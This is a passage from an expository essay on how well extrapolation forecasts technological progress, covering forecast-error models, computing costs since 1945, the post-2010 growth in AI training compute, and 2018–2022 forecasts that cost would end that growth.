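The record since 1945 supports a weaker version of Kurzweil's claim. The broad trend in computing outlasted its components, although its growth rate varied more than fourfold from decade to decade. Computing costs were already falling by about a third a year before anyone made an integrated circuit, and they kept falling as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and microprocessors replaced separate transistors. From 1982 to 2001, computer power also grew faster than the number of transistors on a chip.

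### A model of forecast error

Computing is a single case, and people study it because it went so well. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how well extrapolation works across many technologies. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and it is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock n(t) is random, with a standard deviation K that differs between technologies. When forecasters fit a straight line to past costs, they treat a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, so the next year starts from the new cost.

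The forecast takes the latest cost and extends it at the average rate of the last m yearly changes. After τ years, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the combined variance of τ future shocks, each with variance K². The second comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the error by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². A longer record shrinks only the second term. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, and at longer horizons the second term is larger.

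In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year (μ = −0.50), with K = 0.24. The table shows how far above or below the forecast the actual price could be in nine cases out of ten.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in price | Error factor with 5 yearly changes | Error factor with 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 3.5 | 2.6 |
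| 10 | 150-fold | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 52 | 9.8 |

These bands are too narrow because they treat K as known and the shocks as independent. Farmer and Lafond found that part of each year's shock tends to carry over into the next. Their adjustment for this carryover raises the factors after 20 years to about 175 and 22.

Epoch AI's price-performance series for AI chips covers only about three years. Farmer and Lafond also found that prices are more volatile for technologies that improve faster, and their fitted relationship gives a volatility, K, of about 0.32 for a technology improving at 49 percent a year. At that rate, performance per dollar would improve 7.3-fold in five years. If the forecast is based on three yearly changes and shocks are independent, the 90 percent range runs from almost no improvement to about 50-fold. Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate, 36 to 66 percent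 a year, gives a range of only 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold because it reflects uncertainty in the fitted line but not lasting shocks.

### Testing the model on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, making forecasts from a date in the past and comparing them with what happened. At every possible date, they used the previous six years of costs (five yearly changes) to forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. They divided each error by the technology's recent volatility so they could pool products as different as milk and hard drives.

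The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond set the carry-over parameter to 0.63 to match them. Estimated from the individual records, the parameter is only about 0.25, though such short series give poor estimates. Some of the extra error could instead come from changes in the drifts, which the higher parameter would hide.

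Farmer and Lafond found that longer records produced better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If technologies' average rates of improvement changed often, older data should have made the forecasts worse. At long horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, as one would expect if some technologies were running into limits. However, this bias was not statistically significant for horizons up to 11 years, and few records were long enough to measure it well beyond that.

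### Does progress follow time or production?

In the random walk model, progress depends only on time. The main alternative is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft costs in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles, so progress slows if production growth slows.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and a steady exponential fall in cost over time did almost as well. A rule that combined time and production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

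The two leading rules are hard to tell apart because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production grows by the same percentage every year, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production also falls by a fixed percentage each year. The rules give different predictions only when production growth changes, and Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few such cases to choose between them.

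*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) later tested the two rules on 51 technologies, letting shocks accumulate as in the random walk. The Wright's law forecasts used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have, but the two rules still performed about equally well. Other studies favor one rule or the other. The paper cites a 2008 study that found Wright's law far superior, and a 2016 study in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

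A forecast that has AI spending slow but extends the past improvement in chips per dollar assumes that progress depends on time rather than on production. Under Wright's law, if the logarithm of cumulative chip production grew half as fast, the logarithm of the price of computation would also fall half as fast.

### Missing technologies and broken trends

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline. Those 13 included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14 percent a year. Removing them makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but the test used each technology's complete record, which no forecaster at the time could have seen. A technology that improved for some years and then stalled or reversed could fail the test, and removing it would also remove the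 bad forecasts made while it was improving.

Other technologies never entered the database. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, in units that stayed comparable over time. A product that failed quickly can't meet that condition, and few people compile price histories for abandoned products. When Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis on random halves of their dataset, the results barely changed. This shows that no small group of technologies drives the result, but it can't correct for technologies missing from both halves.

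The mix of technologies also limits what the hindcasts can show about computing. Thirty-nine of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and only four are electronic hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those records stop just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of making many of these chemicals.

The model assumes constant drift, and a regime change breaks that assumption. Farmer and Lafond reply that their records contain several clear breaks, and that the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. On average, the breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a possible break makes extrapolation worthless. The measured errors give a base rate for forecasters who know only a technology's past costs, but they are less useful to someone with evidence that a particular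 input is about to run short.

Processors after 2005 show how well the model works when a trend breaks. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) used standard benchmarks and chip prices to extend Nordhaus's work to 2022. On average across four benchmarks, the cost of computation on ordinary processors fell 36 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, and 3 percent a year after that. Extrapolating the first rate from 2005 would have underestimated the cost by a factor of 11 in 2015 and about 200 in 2022.

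The model's 90 percent band for 2015 allows an error of up to 26-fold, given only five yearly changes in the data, a volatility typical for that rate of progress, and independent shocks. The 11-fold miss falls well within that band. The band for 2022 allows 170-fold, and the 2022 miss falls just outside it. The model does fairly well, but mainly because its bands are so wide. A long record counts in the model as stronger evidence that the drift will stay the same, so if 30 years of data had shown the same steady trend, the band for 2022 would have allowed only a 21-fold error, and the miss would have been ten times that limit.

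### Computation per dollar since 2005

GPUs kept improving faster than ordinary processors. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computation on GPUs fell 28 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. The table converts these results, and those of Nordhaus and Epoch AI, into growth in computation per dollar.

| Hardware and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
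|---|---|---|
| All devices, before 1945 (Nordhaus) | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| Computers, 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| Computers, 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| Computers, 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Computers, 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Computers, 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| Computers, 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Ordinary processors, 2005–2015 (Coyle and Hampton) | 23% | 3.4 years |
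| Ordinary processors, 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| GPUs, 2006–2015 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| GPUs, 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years |

The rows use different benchmarks, so small differences between them mean little, but the slowdown after 2005 is too large to dismiss for that reason. Switching to GPUs kept the broad trend rising, but much more slowly than in the two decades before 2005. Not everyone switched, and Coyle and Hampton had no data on the share of computing that GPUs made up. They estimate that the average cost of computation fell 4 percent a year after 2015 if that share reached 5 percent by 2022, and 17 percent a year if it reached half.

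Nvidia's GB300 AI chip of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016, after inflation, and does about 200 times as much work. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar over nine years, or 49 percent a year, which is close to the pace from 1945 to 1975. This comparison also extends further back than Epoch AI's three-year series.

This result depends heavily on the type of computation measured. Epoch AI measures the peak speed of low-precision arithmetic, adjusted for the number of bits, and recent chips have special circuits for the matrix calculations that neural networks need. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic outside those circuits, the GB300 is only about eight times as fast as the P100, according to Nvidia's specifications, a gain of less than 50% per dollar in nine years. Epoch AI's measure is the relevant one for training neural networks, but progress per dollar nearly stopped for many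 other programs.

Epoch AI's series also uses purchase prices and ends with 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 had risen 40 percent by early 2026, as demand for AI models exceeded the supply of chips. At the new price, a renter's dollar bought 29 percent less computation on the same chip.

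## The rise in training compute after 2010

Computation per dollar grew more slowly after 2005 than in the two decades before, but around 2010 the compute used to train AI systems began to grow much faster. Until then it had doubled every 17 to 29 months, close to the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Afterwards it doubled every 4 to 9 months, and modern AI forecasts extrapolate from this second period.

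If training compute had kept doubling every 21 months, it would have grown about 100-fold between 2010 and 2022. At the measured doubling time of 5.6 months, it grew about 50 million-fold. A forecast for 2022 that extended the earlier trend from 2010 would have been too low by a factor of about 500,000.

### Measuring seventy years of training runs

These doubling times come from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 121 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. A milestone system had to learn, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers used their own judgment for systems from 2020 onward because these had little time to collect citations.

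Where a paper did not report its training compute, the researchers estimated it by counting the operations in the model or from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. They expect most of the estimates to be right within a factor of about two. The figures cover only the final training run, not the trial runs developers use to choose settings.

| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
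|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21 months | 17–29 |
| 2010–2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17 |

Many histories date the era of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) from 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards (GPUs), easily beat older methods in a well-known competition. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006, and by 2010 deep networks were already beating older methods at tasks such as reading handwritten digits. The choice of start date makes almost no difference, since the doubling time for training compute is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012.

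The evidence for the third row of the table is weaker. In late 2015, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo used far more compute than the trend predicted, and other companies followed with systems that used 10 to 100 times the predicted amount. Sevilla and colleagues treat these systems as a separate trend. They picked them out by eye, then set a numerical threshold to match. Choosing systems for being far above the main trend guarantees a gap between the two groups, so the gap is weak evidence that two trends exist. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

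### The estimate of 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez in 2018, had estimated faster growth. It used 15 systems and found that training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. A 2019 addendum added older systems and found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012, so OpenAI had already found the change in growth rate with much less data.

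When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the same five years, 2012 to 2017, they had 31 systems and got a doubling time of 3.7 months. The two studies' results are therefore similar for that period and differ overall mainly because one study continues to 2022. The trend may have slowed after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues favor another explanation, that the very large systems of 2015 to 2017 made a steady trend look steeper than it was. Regular-scale systems doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after it, which fits their explanation, although the intervals around these estimates are wide.

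The 3.4-month doubling time came from a short period that ended with an exceptional system. Fitting a line from an ordinary starting point to a record-breaking end point gives a slope that is too steep.

### More chips and more money

OpenAI attributed the growth partly to better hardware but mainly to researchers "repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel", and to their willingness to pay for them. It divided the period into stages:

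| Years | Typical large training run | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Rarely used GPUs | Ordinary processors |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs | Few labs had the infrastructure for more |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs | Diminishing returns from adding chips |
| 2016–2017 | Hundreds of chips or more | Depended on the application |

The diminishing returns came from the usual way of dividing the work. Each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the chips then combine their results into one correction. With more chips, each correction draws on more examples, but beyond some point the extra examples hardly improve it. After 2016, researchers learned to train with much larger batches of examples. They also turned to methods that were easier to divide among chips, such as having a program try thousands of network designs at once.

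OpenAI's appendix has enough detail to compare AlexNet with one of those searches, a Google project called Neural Architecture Search.

| | AlexNet, 2012 | Neural Architecture Search, 2016 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 800 | 400× |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 28 days | 5× |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.7× |
| Assumed utilisation | 33% | 33% | none |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 5,400× |

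On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for 70 percent of the increase and faster chips for only 11 percent. This comparison somewhat favors parallelism, because the search trained 12,800 small networks with little need for communication between them. For large training runs since 2018, the share due to extra chips is only about two fifths, though Epoch AI found that it was nearly half for the five largest models.

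On Coyle and Hampton's figures, computation per dollar on GPUs grew by only 21 to 39 percent a year in this period, while training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year. That leaves a factor of more than three a year, most of which must have come from higher spending on each training run. Before 2010, a developer with a steady budget could expect compute to grow about as fast as hardware got cheaper. Afterwards, the limits were how much developers would spend and how many chips they could use at once.

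The cost estimates from the time are rough. Sevilla and colleagues cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, which is hard to reconcile with the AlphaGo Zero estimate.

### The slow years before 2010

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) that AI researchers bought cheaper machines as computing got cheaper. The match with Moore's law before 2010 therefore may not mean that budgets were constant and hardware prices set the pace. By his account, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second. Researchers used computers costing millions of dollars in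 the 1960s and workstations costing about $10,000 by the mid-1980s, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer was just as fast.

This is compatible with the trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted, which rises about 100,000-fold over the same thirty years, because their measure is total operations and Moravec's is speed. On the fitted line, a milestone system took roughly 7 × 10^5 operations to train in 1960 and 8 × 10^10 in 1990. At a million operations a second, the first takes under a second and the second takes about a day. Researchers could have followed the whole trend by running the same computer for longer.

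This reconciliation is rough, since one floating-point operation could take several instructions on the machines of the time, and the line was fitted to 19 systems over almost six decades. Even so, it means that a doubling time near two years does not by itself show that hardware prices were the binding constraint. OpenAI was also cautious about the cause, suggesting a combination of the compute researchers could get and their willingness to spend on larger experiments. It also noted that the booms and busts in AI funding hardly show up in the series.

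### What earlier forecasters assumed about budgets

Several people had forecast the arrival of human-level AI from hardware trends long before 2010. They estimated how much computation the brain performs and worked out when a computer could match it. Their dates depended heavily on how much they thought someone would pay for that computer.

| Forecast | Power needed (operations per second) | Assumed price of the machine | Date for the hardware |
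|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | About a million times an AI lab's computer | $1 million | About 1988 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | About $100 million | 2004–2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | About 2020 |

The first of these, from Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), relied on linking up to a million small processors in parallel. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his assumptions changed. In the early 1970s he imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he hoped for a supercomputer like those at the nuclear weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he waited for a $10,000 machine and later for a $1,000 one. His estimate of the computing power needed also rose 100-fold,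 but much of the delay in his forecasts came from his lower expectations of funding.

By 1998 Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of the human brain's computing power, but that nobody would use them for AI. He reasoned that a $20 million computer was too valuable to use to imitate one person when people were plentiful and cheap, so AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable".

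The argument treats a human-level system as a single worker, but software can be copied. In the same paper, Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside each robot, and then copy the results into every robot they sold. A company that can spread the cost of training over millions of copies has a reason to spend far more than $1,000 on it, but Moravec did not adjust his dates to account for this.

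He also described an exception that in hindsight resembles AlphaGo. Chess programs had escaped the long freeze because computer companies lent them their best machines for the publicity. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the brain.

The economist Robin Hanson raised the weakness about budgets in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), asking whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the most powerful one. If the typical computer mattered, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If the most powerful one mattered, Moravec needed to show how powerful it had been between 1960 and 1990. Moravec replied with a small model in which the price of computing halves every year. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary machines get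 enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, and ten researchers with $10 million machines get it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson answered that the model needed a production function for researchers and computers. The lack of one is still the main gap in such forecasts.

In the same exchange, Moravec conceded that "maybe Microsoft or someone else" would greatly increase its researchers' computing power, which he thought would speed up the work somewhat. By 2022, Microsoft had reportedly given OpenAI $500 million in computing credits.

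The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from supercomputers instead of home computers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), he expected the best supercomputer to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008. He expected leading AI labs to have the same computing power within another ten years, or sooner if funders came to appreciate the potential. In a postscript from 2000, he argued that the relevant measure was how much computing power $100 million would buy.

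This part of Bostrom's forecast did well. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 in 2005, and Google's 800 GPUs in 2016 delivered about ten times that at the assumed utilisation. But he also thought that even massive extra funding would add only modestly to computing power in the short term. He was thinking of the size of the world's largest computer, whereas AI researchers in 2010 were using a tiny fraction of the computing power that already existed, so their use could grow much more.

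Ray Kurzweil told Forbes, in *Long Live AI* (2005), that 10^16 calculations a second would cost $1,000 by around 2020. His book of the same year, *The Singularity Is Near*, also assumed that the world's annual spending on computation would rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, or about 10 percent a year, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). That spending covers every computer sold, so it doesn't show how much one company might spend on training one system.

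Moravec's price forecast has held up better than Kurzweil's. In early 2023, with most of the decade left, $1,000 bought AI chips with about a third of the speed Moravec had forecast for the 2020s, although these were specialised chips not used in home computers. Kurzweil's 10^16 would have cost about $290,000 instead of $1,000. That difference matters very little to a company that spends millions of dollars on a training run, though it matters a great deal to a household. Moravec and Bostrom both knew that a change in funding could bring their dates forward, but neither forecast such a change.

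### Why the break was hard to see

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute began growing faster around 2010, with no noticeable jump in its level. A change in growth rate takes time to show. After one year at the new rate, a typical system would be only about three times above the old trend line. The fit for 2010 to 2016 implies that individual systems typically miss their own trend line by about a factor of ten, so the first few systems after the change could easily have fit the old trend.

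The data available by 2016 were enough to show that training compute was growing faster than before. The 20 systems from 2010 to 2016 give a doubling time between 3.9 and 8.5 months, which rules out anything close to the old rate. But the earliest previous count that Sevilla and colleagues review is OpenAI's, from 2018. People missed the change for several years partly because nobody was tracking training compute over time.

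In 2024 Epoch AI looked for further breaks after 2010, using 333 notable models. It compared a single exponential with three alternatives: a change in growth rate, a change in growth rate combined with a jump, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, so Epoch AI used a score that penalises curves for extra parameters. It also repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see whether the result depended on a few models. The table shows how often each alternative beat the single exponential.

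| Alternative | All notable models | The ten largest models to date at each release |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate | 42% | 100% |
| Jump and change in growth rate | 46% | 100% |
| Hyperbolic growth | 24% | 0% |

Across all notable models, no alternative fit reliably better than a single exponential with growth of 4.1-fold a year. This does not prove that growth was steady, and Epoch AI said that it could not rule out an acceleration. If the growth rate did change, the data are consistent with a date anywhere from 2013 to 2023, and estimates of the later rate ranged from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year.

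Among the largest models, however, growth in training compute slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year if AlphaGo Zero and a related system are left out and 3.3 times if they are included. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that researchers in 2010 had a "compute overhang", meaning they were using much less compute than they could have bought. They could therefore scale up quickly by moving to small clusters of GPUs, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

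The number of chips per training run fits this explanation. It grew about 4.5-fold a year between AlexNet and Google's search in 2016. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports slower growth after that, from 800 chips to the 16,384 that Meta used for a language model in 2024, or about 1.5-fold a year. These training runs are hand-picked, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, part of the growth before 2018 was a one-time catch-up, and forecasters should not have expected it to continue.

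### What OpenAI expected in 2018

In *AI and Compute*, OpenAI wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". It pointed out that startups were designing AI chips and that researchers could combine several new ways to use chips in parallel. It added that companies used most of their neural network hardware to run finished models, so they could move many more chips to training. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI thought absolute limits were still far away and the trend could last several more years.

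It also cautioned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, that physics would limit their efficiency, and that past trends could not show how long growth would last. In the 2019 addendum, OpenAI said it was "very uncertain" about future compute use.

The 3.4-month doubling did not continue. At that rate, training compute would have grown 550-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that puts the actual increase at 1.5-fold. A forecast based on the trend would therefore have been too high by a factor of nearly 400. This does not make OpenAI's statement false, because it had warned only against being sure that the trend would stop.

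A slower version of the trend predicted training compute much better. Epoch AI later calculated that growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. However, those growth rates drew on data that nobody had in 2020. The data available then showed growth of 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on which models one counted, which would have predicted between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 falls within that range, but the top is almost nine times the bottom.

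## Forecasts that cost would end the compute trend, 2018–2022

When OpenAI published its trend in 2018, training compute was growing about tenfold a year and hardware was getting cheaper much more slowly. The cost of a record training run was therefore rising almost as fast as its compute, and no budget can grow like that for long. Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers tried to work out when the money would run out. Most of their forecasts come down to one formula:

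years left = log(most that anyone would pay ÷ cost today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of cost)

The most that anyone would pay is a guess, but errors in it matter less because the predicted end of the trend depends on the logarithm of that amount. If costs grow tenfold a year, setting the ceiling ten times too low makes the predicted date one year earlier. At 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's current estimate of cost growth, the same mistake makes it 1.8 years earlier. The growth rate matters more, and most of these forecasts based theirs on OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time.

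### Carey's ceiling and Brockman's five years

Carey (2018) applied this argument in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, within two months of OpenAI's publication. Carey assumed that compute doubled every 3.5 months while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. On those assumptions, the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from a cost of $10 million, a rough figure for AlphaGo Zero including its preliminary runs.

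| Who pays | Ceiling | Basis for the ceiling | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology company | $20 billion | Yearly research budget of Amazon or Google | 3.7–4.6 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 1% of GDP, as for the Manhattan Project | 4.9–6.0 |
| The US government, with a 1,000-fold gain from new hardware | $200 billion | As above | 8.2–10.2 |

Carey summarised this as 3.5 to 10 years, which puts the end of the trend between early 2022 and 2028. These were upper bounds, and Carey noted that the trend could end sooner if AI research proved less economically useful. The footnotes combine the two growth rates slightly wrongly. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.3 years per tenfold rise in cost, which shortens the limits by 7 or 8 percent.

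In a footnote, Carey quoted the opposite forecast and called it bold. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", with only proven hardware. On Carey's figures, the trend would by then already have become too expensive for any private budget, and the government could have kept up for at most another year.

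### The price of a better score

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, instead asked how much compute a given improvement in results would take. They first estimated this from theory. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. In a network with more adjustable parameters than examples, the number of parameters has to grow along with the data, and compute is proportional to the product of the two. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times (4 × 4) the compute.

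In practice, the compute requirements looked much worse. The researchers examined 1,058 papers and found that halving the error on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, took about 500 times the compute. A cruder measure, based on the hardware each team used, put the increase at about 16,000 times. Extrapolating from this second measure, the researchers estimated that a model with 5 percent error would cost about $100 billion to train, while one with 11.5 percent error had cost about $1 million. An exponential curve fitted the same data about equally well but gave $10^19 for 5 percent error, so the dollar figures show little more than that the target would be too expensive.

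Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They concluded that deep learning would soon have to become much more efficient or be replaced by other methods, though they gave no date.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected in an online discussion that the 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* had ignored a dozen papers on scaling. A 2022 revision does discuss earlier scaling research. The objection matters because scaling studies usually vary the size of one design, while the paper compared designs by many teams. Wasteful models in such a comparison make progress look more expensive than it has to be.

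Thompson and colleagues' extrapolation was far off for object detection. The best error on the COCO benchmark in their data was 46.7 percent, and their fitted curve put a 30 percent error at 10^32 FLOP. In 2023 the detector Co-DETR reached 34 percent. By the curve, this should have taken more than 10^29 FLOP, hundreds of times the compute of the largest training run of any kind known in 2026. Better methods had made the curve irrelevant. Thompson and colleagues had said such methods would be necessary, so the result counts against their cost projections but not against their conclusion.

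### Spending that slows before it stops

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra forecast spending, hardware prices and algorithms separately. The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Growth in spending would then slow to a doubling every two years, long before spending reached its ceiling of 1 percent of GDP. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, so training compute would grow only about 1.9-fold a year after 2025. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

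Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) made a similar forecast. It estimated that the cost of final training runs had grown 3.1-fold a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, but only 1.6-fold a year for the 25 large-scale systems since late 2015. Its best guess, based on the slower rate, was that the cost of a training run would rise from $380 million in 2025 to $233 billion, about 1 percent of US GDP, in 2040. At the faster rate, the cost would reach that level in 2032.

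The report also gave two reasons to doubt the slower rate. Early outliers such as AlphaGo Zero made later systems look modest, and if the largest systems grew more slowly than the rest, ordinary systems would soon overtake them. The slowdown has not happened so far, and Epoch AI's current 3.5-fold rate is slightly above the faster of the two earlier rates.

### The stall after 2018

Alex Lyzhov argued in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the trend had already ended, at about the time OpenAI described it. Compute for the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have taken a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

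Readers disputed the estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, and their discussion shows how uncertain such counts are. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend, but Lyzhov got 2 × 10^23. The earlier calculation had assumed 600 agents training for 14 days each, based on one reading of an ambiguous sentence in DeepMind's announcement, while Lyzhov counted 12 agents training for 44 days. Another reader then found that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards that hold several chips, and correcting this lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22. The highest and lowest estimates differ 40-fold, even though DeepMind had published a paper about the system.

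If the trend stopped in 2018, cost in Carey's sense can't have been the reason. The most expensive experiment so far had cost about $10 million, and Carey's ceiling for a private company was 2,000 times higher. Gwern suggested that disruptions to supply and demand were partly responsible and that the stall might be temporary. Another commenter thought that research money was finite and that a larger model would need a purpose, either revenue or an experiment in which size mattered. Epoch AI later attributed the stall to developers having used up the easy gains from moving to small clusters of GPUs. These explanations all describe limits on what companies were ready to do in 2018. Forecasters who calculated the most the economy could afford were measuring a limit that was not yet holding compute back.

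### Lohn and Musser's end date

In *AI and Compute*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) made the most detailed case that the trend could not last. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and it cost about $450 on Google's AI chips at full speed. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. OpenAI's trendline reached just over one million at the end of 2021, which would have cost more than $450 million. They then compared the cost of following the trendline with the cost of famous projects.

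| Project | Cost | When one training run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo programme (one year, as a share of today's GDP) | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Entire US economy | US GDP | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser expected the compute trend to last at most three more years, thought it certain to fail long before 2026, and suspected that it might have broken already. If the price of computation halved every four years, the cost of a training run would pass US GDP only five months later than at constant prices. If the price halved every two years, the delay would be eleven months.

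They gave two further reasons. The first was that by the end of 2025, a single model on the trendline would have needed every GPU in every data centre for three years. The second was that even with enough chips, passing results between thousands of processors might be the main obstacle to larger models. Some experts doubted that developers could spread a model like GPT-3 over many more chips than they already used. Microsoft and Nvidia had used 4,480 GPUs for a language model in 2021, and Meta used 16,384 in 2024, so the obstacle was at least not immediate.

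The brief contains evidence that the break from the trend had already happened. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trendline predicted for its release date, and the largest model Nvidia had described would have been a year behind the line. Yet the introduction states that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. Lohn and Musser did expect growth to slow rather than stop abruptly.

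In a side calculation, they estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days of training compute, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This came close to the figure for the real GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at about half that.

### A gradual return to Moore's law

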